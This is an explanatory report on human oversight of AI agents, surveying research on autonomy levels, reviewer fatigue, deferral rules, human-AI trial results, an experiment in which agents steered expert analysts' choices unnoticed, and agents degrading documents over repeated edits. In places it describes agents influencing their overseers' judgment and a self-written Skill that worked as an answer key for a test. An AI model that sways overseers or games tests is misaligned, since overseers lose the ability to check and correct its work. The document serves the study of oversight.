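Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), four researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. They sort systems into five levels by how much the model controls. At the first level, the model's text has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between two routes. At the third, it picks a tool and its inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, the fully autonomous level, it writes and runs new code, and the researchers list the system alone as being in control.

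"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" compares the benefits and risks of agents under 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, using claims from products, industry surveys and news reports. It concedes that agents could save time, help a blind person use a busy staircase, and treat customers more consistently than staff whose mood and sleep vary. But it argues that risk grows as people give up control. The limits people set cover a fixed range of actions, while a system that writes its own code can keep creating actions outside that range. The paper recommends semi-autonomous systems, which leave some control with people, and finds no clear benefit in full autonomy.

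One historical argument for keeping the human check comes from a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found there was no attack. The case strongly supports requiring a human decision before a nuclear launch. It offers less support for human approval in general, because the people in 1980 had independent evidence to consult, and someone approving an agent's summary often has none.

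The line is hard to place. GPT-4 with Code Interpreter wrote and ran new code in 2023, which would put it at the highest level, yet it had no internet access and could do little damage. Mitchell and colleagues also give a narrower definition, under which a fully autonomous system writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints". That definition is easier to defend, but it makes the classification depend on the constraints, and it would permit a coding agent in a sealed test environment.

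Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could offset human error and irrationality, and that very capable systems might help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over even those systems. A more serious objection is that Mitchell and colleagues compare full autonomy with effective human control, but a semi-autonomous system is fully autonomous in practice if the person approves everything.

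### Oversight that wears down the overseer

Mitchell and Ghosh, with Samir Passi of the research institute Data & Society, argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them.

Human checks become less reliable partly because of how developers design agents. An agent may interrupt its user dozens of times with harmless requests, which teaches the user to click "approve". Evidence of a mistake may be in the agent's reasoning, the inputs to a tool or a change of plan, and this material accumulates faster than anyone can read it. People also lose skills over months. A clerk who no longer calculates overtime slowly loses the ability to see when a calculation is wrong. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. The more a machine can do, the less practice its operator gets,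 but the operator still has to take over when something unusual goes wrong.

If this is right, the worked examples above overstate the value of human review. They kept the clerk's catch rate at 60% as the agent's error rate fell from 10% to 2%, but a clerk who rarely sees an error may become worse at spotting one.

The three researchers propose several remedies. The clerk could write down a figure before seeing the agent's, calculate some pay without the agent each month, or take turns with colleagues. The company could plant known errors and give anyone who misses them a break or more training. It could also stop people from approving output they profit from. These measures take time, and the formula gives a rough limit on what they are worth. When a wrong payment costs $1,000, raising the clerk's catch rate from 60% to 80% saves $20 per change if the agent errs on 10% of changes, but only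 $4 if it errs on 2%. The measures therefore become harder to justify as the agent improves, unless the stakes are high.

Critics may say that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The three researchers respond that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise a plan that is still unfolding. They accept that better explanations would help, but reading an explanation takes attention that tired users no longer have, and a fluent explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer.

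The researchers also reject the idea that better training will make oversight unnecessary, because much of that training relies on ratings from the same tired people. This argument is strong when a model learns from human approval, but much weaker when it learns from a proof checker, which doesn't tire. The full cycle, in which weak oversight trains agents to weaken oversight further, is also still a hypothesis, and the researchers call it a "potential" feedback loop.

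### Passing on only the doubtful cases

Learning to defer is a middle course between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. The system answers the cases it is likely to get right and passes the others to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two parts together, one that answers and one that decides who should answer. If all mistakes are equally bad and asking the person has no downside, the best rule is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely as the model to be right on that case. Under an older rule that ignores the person's ability, if asking for help is counted as 5% as bad as a mistake, the model answers only when it is at least 95% sure.

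Suppose the payroll agent is right on 98% of ordinary changes but only 70% of unusual ones, the clerk is right on 92% of both, and four changes in five are ordinary. Alone, the agent is right 92.4% of the time and the clerk 92%. If the agent passes the unusual changes to the clerk, together they are right 96.8% of the time, and the clerk handles only a fifth of the changes.

Deferral can also make human review save money when reviewing every change would lose it. Suppose the agent with the 2% error rate flags the tenth of its changes it rates most doubtful, and these contain 80% of its errors. The error rate among the flagged changes is then 16%. The original clerk, who catches 60% of errors and spoils 2% of correct changes, saves about $59 on each flagged change he reviews. This averages $5.92 per change across all the agent's changes, compared with a loss of $27.60 per change if he reviews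 them all.

All this depends on the agent identifying which cases are doubtful. A system is calibrated if about 90% of the answers it rates as 90% likely to be right are in fact right. If the agent assigns 98% confidence to the unusual changes, the clerk never sees them. If it assigns only 80% to the ordinary ones, the clerk has to check nearly everything. A clerk with time for 50 changes a day needs only a correct ranking from most to least doubtful. But deciding how many changes the clerk should see requires accurate probabilities, because the rule compares the agent's chance of being right with the clerk's.

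A system's ability to pass the right cases to people can matter more than a small difference in accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 29.6% of cases and the other 39.2%, probably because the first was better at flagging its own mistakes.

Calibration alone doesn't produce the best division of work between the model and the person. Mozannar and Sontag show that a simple model trained on its own may be fitted to every kind of case, when it would be more useful to concentrate on those the person gets wrong. Their method learns which cases those are from a record of the person's past decisions. That record can go out of date, especially if the person now sees only unusual cases and, as Bainbridge feared, gets too little practice on the ordinary ones.

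Agents need more choices than answering or deferring. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, built a controller that chooses whether an agent should ask the user, search for information, take a reversible action or take an irreversible one. To train it, they copied the agent's environment at 1,036 decision points and tried each permitted option. The controller scores an option as

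predicted success − *λ* × cost of interaction − *η* × risk of a critical error

where a critical error is an irreversible action taken without the required permission. The gains were small, the tests used small models, and the researchers don't claim that the predictions are calibrated, only that they can rank the options. The developer also has to choose *λ* and *η*, and so decide how many unnecessary questions are worth asking to prevent one unauthorised payment.

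## Trials of people working with models

The payroll clerk in the last section caught 60% of the agent's errors and spoiled 2% of its correct changes, but both rates were illustrative. Hundreds of experiments have measured how well people perform with an AI system. On average, people do better with one than without, but a person and an AI system together do worse than the better of the two alone.

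### Better than the person, worse than the stronger of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many had several conditions or measures, which gave 370 comparisons in total.

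To put accuracy, error rates and quality scores on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used a measure called Hedges' *g*. Apart from a correction for small samples, it is

*g* = (average together − average of the comparison) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation describes how widely individual scores vary. If it is 10 points on some test, a *g* of 0.5 means a 5-point improvement.

People working with AI scored higher than people alone (*g* = +0.64), but lower than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On the imaginary test, the combination would score 6.4 points above the person alone and 2.3 points below the better of the two.

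The stricter comparison suits a manager who is free to use the AI alone. If the AI does better without the clerk, she can improve the results and save the clerk's time. The comparison is less useful where the law requires a person, or where a few rare mistakes matter more than the average. It also relies on the results to identify the better performer, but a hospital has to decide before it knows whether its doctors or the AI will do better.

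The loss came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination performed better (+0.19). Only 34 comparisons involved creation, and the confidence interval for that gain includes zero, so the evidence that the two kinds of task differ is stronger than the evidence that the combination helps with creation. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that the AI can do. In most of the decision tasks, the AI made the whole decision and then the person made it again.

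The difference was larger when the experiments were split by whether the person or the AI did better alone. Adding the AI raised the person's score (+0.46) when the person was stronger, but adding the person lowered the AI's score (−0.54) when the AI was stronger.

### The same pattern with generative AI

None of those experiments used a current model, and most used older kinds of AI that classify or predict rather than write. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Almost none of those papers had been in the first review.

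| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---:|---:|
| Together, against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The confidence intervals overlap, so the change from −0.23 to −0.35 is not good evidence that the loss has grown. The second figure also comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most researchers never tested the AI on its own. An experiment without that test can show that an assistant helps a doctor, but not whether the two together do better than the assistant alone.

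The newer review has two further weaknesses. It includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably contains few trials of the latest models, and AI agents did nearly all the work, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had an agent built on a different family of models check more. They call their own check a sanity check rather than a test of reliability.

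Still, in a largely separate set of experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people gained more from the AI when it was better than they were at the task. The AI outperformed people mainly on decision tasks, while the two performed about equally well on creation tasks. As models overtake people at more kinds of decision, the person with the final say will more often be worse at the decision than the model.

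### How many errors people catch

A combined score sets limits on a reviewer's catch rate, though it doesn't give the rate directly. In their first review, Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which online workers did several tasks with AI systems of the same accuracy, and the results differed greatly between two of the tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
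|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Treat the worker as a reviewer of the AI's answers, 27% of which are wrong. With the catch rate *d* and the spoiling rate *f* from the payroll example, the change in accuracy is

0.27 × *d* − 0.73 × *f*

With the birds, the AI was wrong 27% of the time and the workers raised accuracy by 17 points, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors (0.17 / 0.27), and more if they changed any correct answers to wrong ones. With the hotel reviews, accuracy fell by 4 points, so they must have changed at least 5% of the correct answers to wrong ones. If they corrected 30% of the errors there, they changed about 17% of the correct answers to wrong ones.

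The 60% catch rate in the payroll example is therefore realistic for people who are good at the task, but the 2% rate of false corrections may be too low for people who aren't. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling which of its answers to trust.

Doctors can also misjudge when to rely on an AI system. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) describes radiologists who worked with CheXpert, an AI system that reads scans. They often overruled its confident predictions but accepted its uncertain ones over their own better judgment. Under the deferral rule in the last section, they would have done the reverse, relying on themselves mainly when CheXpert was uncertain. The radiologists could not easily tell when to trust CheXpert, and it had no access to the patient histories and conversations that they use to interpret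 a scan. CheXpert is not a language model, and a doctor can't question it about its reasons. If a system can answer questions, its answers might make its mistakes easier to spot, or might make them more convincing.

People who don't know the answer are especially poor reviewers. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian news article, summarises five experiments that Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro ran with 3,132 people and released in July 2026. Participants answered hard questions and could always say that they didn't know. Some saw a suggestion from an AI, which was always wrong. They admitted ignorance far less often, their accuracy fell to about a third of the level without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. The experiments show that the option to say "I don't know" offers little protection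 once people have seen a plausible answer. They can't show whether a real assistant's advice would do harm on balance, because no real assistant is wrong every time.

How a company describes the AI can also change how closely people check it. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports a study of more than 1,200 managers, who caught 18% fewer errors when the researchers presented the AI as an employee. The managers also took less responsibility for the errors and assigned more to the AI. In the example where the agent errs on 10% of changes, an 18% drop in the payroll clerk's catch rate, from 60% to about 49%, would halve the saving from his review. BCG is a consultancy summarising its own research, so the exact figure needs independent confirmation.

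### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

The tasks in all these experiments had right answers, but much professional work involves choices that don't. Experts who use agents are supposed to make those choices themselves, which Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) calls "the usual assumption". Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with 50 analysts experienced in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect.

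Each analyst used an agent in Claude Code to study data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative had run an advice programme for some of its farms, and the analyst had to recommend whether to extend or end it. During the analysis, the analyst made four choices, each with two reasonable options. For each analyst and choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour.

The analysts did not know this. The agent had to argue honestly for its option, without distorting the data, and concede if the evidence went against that option. A fifth coin flip decided which final recommendation the agent would favour.

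*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options. An article in the Ukrainian news outlet Obozrevatel, *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, reports how often analysts followed the agent on each choice.

| Choice | Options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---:|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield for the money spent | 92% |
| Weighting | By each farm's production, or every farm equally | 90% |
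| Method of comparison | Adjusted levels, or difference-in-differences | 82% |
| Farms covered | All members, or only those enrolled | 81% |

Difference-in-differences compares how much the enrolled farms changed over time with how much the others changed. The alternative compares the farms' productivity directly, after adjusting for other differences between them.

Across the four choices, analysts picked the agent's option 86% of the time. An analyst who ignored the agent would still match it half the time by chance, so the agent determined fewer than 86% of the choices. If analysts followed the agent in 72 choices out of 100 and would have picked the same option regardless in the other 28, they would match it by chance in about 14 of those 28, giving 72 + 14 = 86. Herdağdelen and colleagues likewise report that analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the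 agent favoured it.

Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent presented its argument. According to a Romanian report, Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, they changed their choice 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. The 6% shows how often people change their minds anyway, so the agent caused most of the changes in the 60% group.

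One remedy in the last section was for the payroll clerk to write down a figure before seeing the agent's. In the trial, most analysts gave up their view even though they had stated it first. The remedy may work better for payroll because the clerk can settle a disagreement by recalculating the figure, whereas no calculation can settle whether a cooperative should care more about its land or its money.

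### What the coin flip proves

In ordinary use, agreement between an analyst and an agent is weak evidence that the agent influenced the analyst, because both may have learned the same standard methods. A trial can rule out this explanation by using a coin flip to decide which measure each analyst's agent favours, since the flip is unrelated to the analyst's training, experience or opinions. If analysts whose agents favour yield per hectare choose it far more often than those whose agents favour the alternative, the agents caused the difference.

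The coin flip can't show why the analysts followed the agent's suggestions. Some may have found the argument convincing, and others may have gone along to save effort. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave this open. Obozrevatel adds that experts often have no firm position when they start an analysis and form one as they work. An analyst who sees little difference between two methods can sensibly save time by taking the agent's suggestion.

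Analysts also made no error by following the agent, since both options were defensible. Researchers usually define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice, and by that definition nobody in this trial over-relied on the agent for these choices, so the trial gives no catch rate for them. The concern is that a cooperative that hires an analyst expects the analyst's experience to determine what counts as productivity, but in most cases here a coin flip determined it.

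The agent had less effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. This effect was not quite statistically significant in the main analysis (*p* = 0.069), but it was in a simpler analysis without adjustments (*p* = 0.037), as TecnoAndroid notes. By then the analysts had an estimate of the programme's effect and a threshold it had to meet, so there was less to disagree about.

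But the estimate depended on the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for those choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. A manager who reviews only the final report can confirm that the recommendation follows from the numbers but still miss the choices that produced those numbers.

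The analysts' own accounts would not have helped the manager much. When explaining their choices afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Repeating a good argument doesn't show carelessness, and the analysts were asked for their reasons, not where they got them. It is more worrying that 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, although the agent had influenced them about as much as it influenced the others.

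Everyday agents may have less influence than those in the trial, because Herdağdelen and colleagues deliberately gave theirs strong preferences to measure the effect. But the trial may also understate the problem. Its coin flips pushed some analysts one way and some the other, so the effects largely cancelled across the group. Analysts who use the same commercial model could all lean the same way, and a reader comparing their reports would mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

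Turner suggests telling the agent in advance to set out each choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. He also wants analysts to be able to say how the alternatives would change the conclusion. Four choices with two options each give only 16 combinations, so an agent could run them all. If the programme looks worthwhile in 15 of them, the choices hardly matter, but if it looks worthwhile in only eight, the cooperative should learn that before it reads any recommendation.

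### The analysts who worked alone

Another 11 analysts did the same task without an agent. Mediafax gives their results alongside those of the 50 who used one.

| | With an agent | Without an agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Analysts | 50 | 11 |
| Median time | 65 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Made a serious error of method | 3 (6%) | 6 (55%) |

We can't conclude that the agent prevented errors and saved 25 minutes, because the 11 analysts without it had chosen to work that way and had less experience on average. Less experienced analysts would probably have been slower and made more mistakes anyway. The coin flips don't correct for this, because they decided what each agent favoured, not who got one. With only 11 people in the group, two or three unusual analysts could also change the percentages a great deal.

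The agent may well have helped, since these models write statistical code well. To find out how much, the researchers would have had to assign people at random to work with or without it.

### Finishing the work or understanding it

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company work on a task that an agent usually gets wrong. There were five each of designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists. Each person had 30 minutes to work with GitHub Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, while thinking aloud. The task came from a hiring test for data scientists that normally allows several days.

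The participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, as stated in the instructions, so they had to construct a substitute for that label. Unless a participant intervened, the agent built the substitute from the same information it then used to make predictions. It might, for example, label everyone with long hours and few meetings as a leaver, and then report that hours and meetings predict leaving. Such a model can score above 90% without having learned anything about who leaves. This flaw, which statisticians call label leakage, affected the work of 11 of the 15 participants who got as far as training a model.

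Ma and colleagues found that people who delegated more finished more of the task but were also more likely to produce an invalid solution. Two designers with little data-science experience completed every required part but could not explain afterwards how their model worked. An expert data scientist, who understood everything about his work, finished an eighth of the task.

The trade-off between finishing and understanding is clear even in this small group. The seven people who understood their work best completed 30% of it on average, while the other eleven with scores for understanding completed 76%. The better-understood work was also somewhat more valid (62% compared with 51%), but that difference could be chance. The 30-minute limit probably made the trade-off stronger, since a careful expert with several days could both understand the work and finish it. Participants chose how much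 to delegate, so the trial can't show that delegation caused the difference.

Expertise helped, but not reliably. The eight participants with the most data-science experience scored 51% for understanding, compared with 22% for the rest. Two of the eight, and none of the others, noticed that their own model was circular. But three of the eight scored zero, including one who had handed the work to three subagents and ran out of time before he could review the result.

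Ma and colleagues used an OpenAI model to propose scores for the finished work, and two people with data-science experience checked all 160. They corrected 15, mostly because the model had also missed label leakage. A company that used a second model to review the first one's work could easily have approved work with this flaw.

People's confidence was also a poor guide to quality. Those who trusted AI more before the session felt more confident in their results afterwards, but their results were no better. Ma and colleagues cite a similar mismatch in METR's 2025 trial of professional open-source developers, who believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The models in that trial are now old, and current ones may well save developers time. But a company that wants to know should measure how long the work takes, because its developers could be wrong even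 about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

One of the experts that Ma and colleagues observed also said that relying on the agent could lead to more reliance, because a person who starts with the agent's version becomes more involved in it than in their own original idea and finds it hard to go back. This loss of understanding happens within half an hour, while the loss of skill that Bainbridge described takes months or years. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their pooled results don't cover that loss of skill.

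### When the person helps

People are most useful when they know something the AI doesn't. The workers who sorted bird pictures were better than the AI and raised its accuracy by 17 points. People with less knowledge also seem easier to sway. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of 240 people who received investment advice from an AI, in which those with less investment experience moved further towards the advice. But the 50 analysts had plenty of relevant experience, and most still followed the agent.

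Dividing the work between a person and an AI may be better than having the person repeat what the AI did. In nearly all the experiments in the 2024 review, the AI gave an answer and the person made the final decision. Only three experiments gave them separate parts of the task from the start, and the average gain over the better of the person or the AI alone (+0.22) could have been due to chance. By 2026 there were more such experiments, and in these the combination did better, relative both to the person alone and to the better of the two. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the experiments with divided work may differ from the others in other ways. The idea fits the radiology case, where the doctors had patient histories that CheXpert lacked. A hospital could have the system measure what is on the scan and have the doctor combine that with the history.

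A reviewer also needs to find out afterwards whether their answer or the model's was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that most of the experiments left out features that help people learn, such as telling them the correct answers. When experiments did give people the correct answers, the combined results of people and AI were somewhat better, though the evidence is tentative.

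Feedback may also explain why researchers disagree about whether an AI should explain its answers. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 review, but in 2026 they were associated with larger gains over the person alone. The reanalysis found that people and AI together did better than the better of the two alone when people received both explanations and feedback, but worse when they received explanations without feedback. A plausible reason is that people can learn which explanations to distrust only if they find out which answers were wrong. A payroll clerk, for example, would need to see each month which changes he approved led to complaints or corrections, and which changes he rejected had been right.

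## Tests of systems that correct themselves without people

A model working without a human reviewer can correct a mistake only if something shows that it made one. In some systems, the only signal is the model's own review of its work. Others have a score that roughly tracks quality, or a proof checker that accepts only valid proofs. How far a system can improve its own work depends heavily on which of these signals it has.

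### A second opinion from the same model

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked language models to review their own answers to reasoning questions without telling them whether the answers were right. Accuracy usually fell. Some earlier researchers had found large gains from self-correction, but they had used the correct answers to tell the model when to stop revising, so it never had the chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

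Those models are long out of date, and newer ones reason at length before they answer, but agents in 2026 had a similar weakness when they wrote instructions for themselves. Li and colleagues, whose human-written Skills raised pass rates by 16.6 points on average, also had three agents write their own. In one session, the agent read the task and wrote a Skill, under instructions not to solve the task. In a new session, the same model attempted the task with that Skill. The agent got no feedback on whether its Skill worked.

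| Model and harness | No Skill | Own Skill | Human-written Skill |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with Skills they wrote themselves than with none, while human-written Skills added 18.2 to 24.8 points. Li and colleagues then read the logs of a few runs, chosen mainly because their results differed greatly between conditions.

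In Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened its own Skills in 10 of the 12 runs examined. That explains why the Skills did not help, but not why the score fell by 11 points, since an unopened Skill should leave the score unchanged. A few runs were missing, but even if all of them would have passed, their absence accounts for only about 1 point of the fall with GPT-5.5 and 3 with Gemini. Most of the fall in these two harnesses remains unexplained.

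The logs from Claude Code suggest a cause that applies only there. Both sessions ran within the same trial, so time spent writing the Skill could leave less time for the task. On one task, the agent had to convert a 3D scene to another file format. While writing its Skill, it produced a correct file and checked it, but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The logs end before the Skill was finished.

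Some Skills that the agent did use contained mistakes. In one task, which was to find the mass of a scanned object, the agent's Skill gave the scan's units as millimetres and included a script to convert them. In two runs, the agent used the script without questioning it and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The human-written Skill included a warning against this assumption. Li and colleagues later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, which weakens the example. A task about measuring vital signs by radar provides a clearer one. The human-written Skill cross-checked the result by another method, while the agent's script had limits so loose that it accepted implausible values.

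The agent's clearest success with a Skill it wrote itself barely counts as one, because the Skill worked as an answer key for one web page and would be little use for another. The task involved a page whose layout jumped around, and Claude wrote the Skill inside the environment where the test would run. The Skill listed the faulty parts of that page and every element that the test would check.

The harm varies a good deal between experiments. An earlier version of the same study, which Jiang and colleagues cite, found a loss of only 1.3 points. *Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Skills written by a different method on the same 87 tasks, with results from 5.7 points worse than no Skill to 2.3 points better. There is good evidence that untested Skills bring little benefit, but weaker evidence that they do harm.

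### Twenty edits with nobody checking

A bad Skill spoils one task, but when an agent keeps working on the same file, its errors stay there and later steps build on them. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this damage with a test called DELEGATE-52. The test has 310 sets of real documents, each with 5 to 10 editing tasks, from 52 fields including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation.

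Researchers normally need a correct version to compare an edit against when they grade it. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing every edit with a second one that reverses it. In one pair, the model splits a non-profit's accounts into a separate file for each category of spending, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger, so any difference in content is an error.

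Each run consisted of ten such round trips, or 20 edits. The model began every edit in a new session, with the current files and some related documents that the edit did not require. It received no information about earlier errors and, after the first edit, had no access to the original.

After each round trip, a program written for that field compared the meaning of the result with that of the original. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score, and the tips count for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms does not.

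By this measure, the best three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) lost an average of 25% of the content after 20 edits. The average loss across all 19 models was 50%. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it keeps at least 98% of the content. Gemini, the best model, was ready in 11 of the 52 fields.

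In individual runs, documents degraded in sudden, large drops, though the averages make the decline look gradual. Most round trips left a document nearly intact, but a few lowered its score by 10 to 30 points or more. These large failures accounted for over 80% of the loss for each of the three best models. By the end, 38.1% of Gemini's runs had included at least one, compared with 49.7% for Opus 4.6 and 55.2% for GPT-5.4. A user of any of these models would have received many documents in good order and others badly damaged, with no indication of which were which.

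### What the compounding formula gets wrong

The formula for long tasks assumes that a model keeps the same share of a document on every round trip. Gemini kept 96.8% after one round trip, so the formula predicts 0.968^10, or 72.2%, after ten. Gemini actually kept 80.9%.

| Model | Kept after one round trip | Predicted after ten | Measured after ten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72.2% | 80.9% |
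| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55.0% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 55.6% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 46.9% | 66.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 30.8% | 49.5% |

The formula overstates the damage for every model in the table. The most likely reason, as in Zhao's example of easy and hard tasks, is that some documents are much easier than others. Suppose four documents in five come through every edit intact and the fifth loses 16% each time. The average after one round trip is again 96.8%, but after ten it is still 83.5%, because the easy documents lose nothing. The large failures fit this explanation. Opus 4.6 had one in 13.7% of its first round trips. If every later round trip had carried the same independent risk, 77% of runs would have had one by the end, but only 49.7% did.

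The slower decline does not mean that difficult documents are safe, because an average of 80.9% can include a ledger that has lost most of its value. Short tests can also mislead. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but finished at 48.3% and 64.1%, so a company that compared them on a single edit would have had no reason to prefer Kimi.

GPT-5.4 did worse on longer documents. It kept 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) but only 59.9% of documents ten times as long. Removing the irrelevant documents raised its score from 71.5% to 77.8%. When Laban and colleagues continued the test to 100 edits, its score dropped below 60% and was still falling, though more slowly.

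A few edits cause most of the damage, so a person who inspects one edit in ten will usually miss them. A program that compares each new version with the last would do better, but what it should look for depends on the model. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a count of ledger entries would reveal. The strongest models mostly altered content, and a count would not detect errors such as a wrong amount.

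Asking another model to compare the two versions is an unreliable substitute. Laban and colleagues tried GPT-5.4 as a judge and found that neither its ratings nor other general-purpose measures explained more than a quarter of the variation in their own scores. An agent that used such ratings to decide whether to undo an edit would often be wrong.

The test differs from office work. Few people split a ledger only to merge it again, and a careful worker keeps the original and can return to it. A round trip also counts errors from two edits, but it misses errors that cancel out, such as converting amounts to euros and back at the same wrong rate. The models tested date from March 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have appeared since. Progress on this test has been quick. GPT-4o kept 14.7% of the content, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, kept 71.5%.

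### Why basic tools did not help

In the main experiment, the models had no tools and wrote out every edited document in full, which gave them many chances to change something by accident. Laban and colleagues therefore gave four models a simple harness with tools to read files, write files and run code. In principle, a model could then change one line without rewriting the rest.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Edits made by running code |
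|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5% | 68.3% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1% | 63.4% | 39% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5% | 52.1% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 40.4% | 10% |

All four models did worse with tools. They made about 8 to 12 tool calls per edit and read two to five times as much text, and models handle long contexts less reliably. They also often used the tools to write the whole file out again, which carries the same risk as before. The two models that made more of their edits by running code lost about 3 points, while the two that rarely did so lost 8 or 9. This suggests that using code may protect the rest of the file, but four models from one company are too few to establish this, and the two that used more code were also the stronger models.

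Laban and colleagues wanted edits that require reading and judgment, so they chose tasks that a short program could not complete alone. The results therefore don't apply to sorting a spreadsheet, which a line of code can do alone.

After the paper attracted attention, the researchers published a clarification, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026). They described DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and warned against treating its harness as typical of commercial products, which can limit the damage with verification, specialised tools and human oversight. The objection is reasonable, and the paper also calls the harness basic. But Microsoft Research gives no measurement of how much those protections help, and Microsoft sells such products.

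*Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) measures the effect of a better way to edit the configuration files that control a company's servers. Programmers usually record a change as a diff, a list of lines to remove and add, with their line numbers. The study tested 415 diffs written by models. When the diffs were applied exactly as written, only 2.7% produced the correct file, mostly because the line numbers were wrong. A program that ignored the numbers and looked for matching text raised this to 67.5% without misplacing any edit.

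GNU patch, a more tolerant program in common use, applied 96.4% of the diffs. But 14.0% of the edits it applied landed in the wrong place or damaged a neighbouring setting, with no error message. When it also ignored spaces, which carry meaning in these files, the share rose to 20.2%. The tolerant program looks better on a dashboard because it rejects so little, but in an unattended system it is more dangerous than the strict one because it guesses where an edit belongs instead of rejecting it.

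*Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* has the model propose only which setting to change and its new value. An ordinary program then finds that setting and replaces the value. This method misplaced no edits in the main test, though it failed on one rare kind of setting that takes its value from elsewhere in the file. The model can still choose the wrong value, but it can no longer damage the rest of the file. The same method could work for ledgers and other structured records, but it would be harder to apply to a novel or a report, where the edit itself requires rewriting.

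### Letting the agent know whether it passed

The agents that wrote their own Skills could not tell whether the Skills worked. SkillPlumber, a system from Tan and colleagues, starts from a Skill the model has written, runs the task, and checks whether the task's tests passed. It can then revise the Skill up to five times.

A failed test doesn't show whether the Skill contains a bad instruction or the agent ignored a good one. SkillPlumber tries to separate these cases by having a model label every instruction in the Skill as followed, not followed, or not relevant in that run. The model isn't shown whether the run passed.

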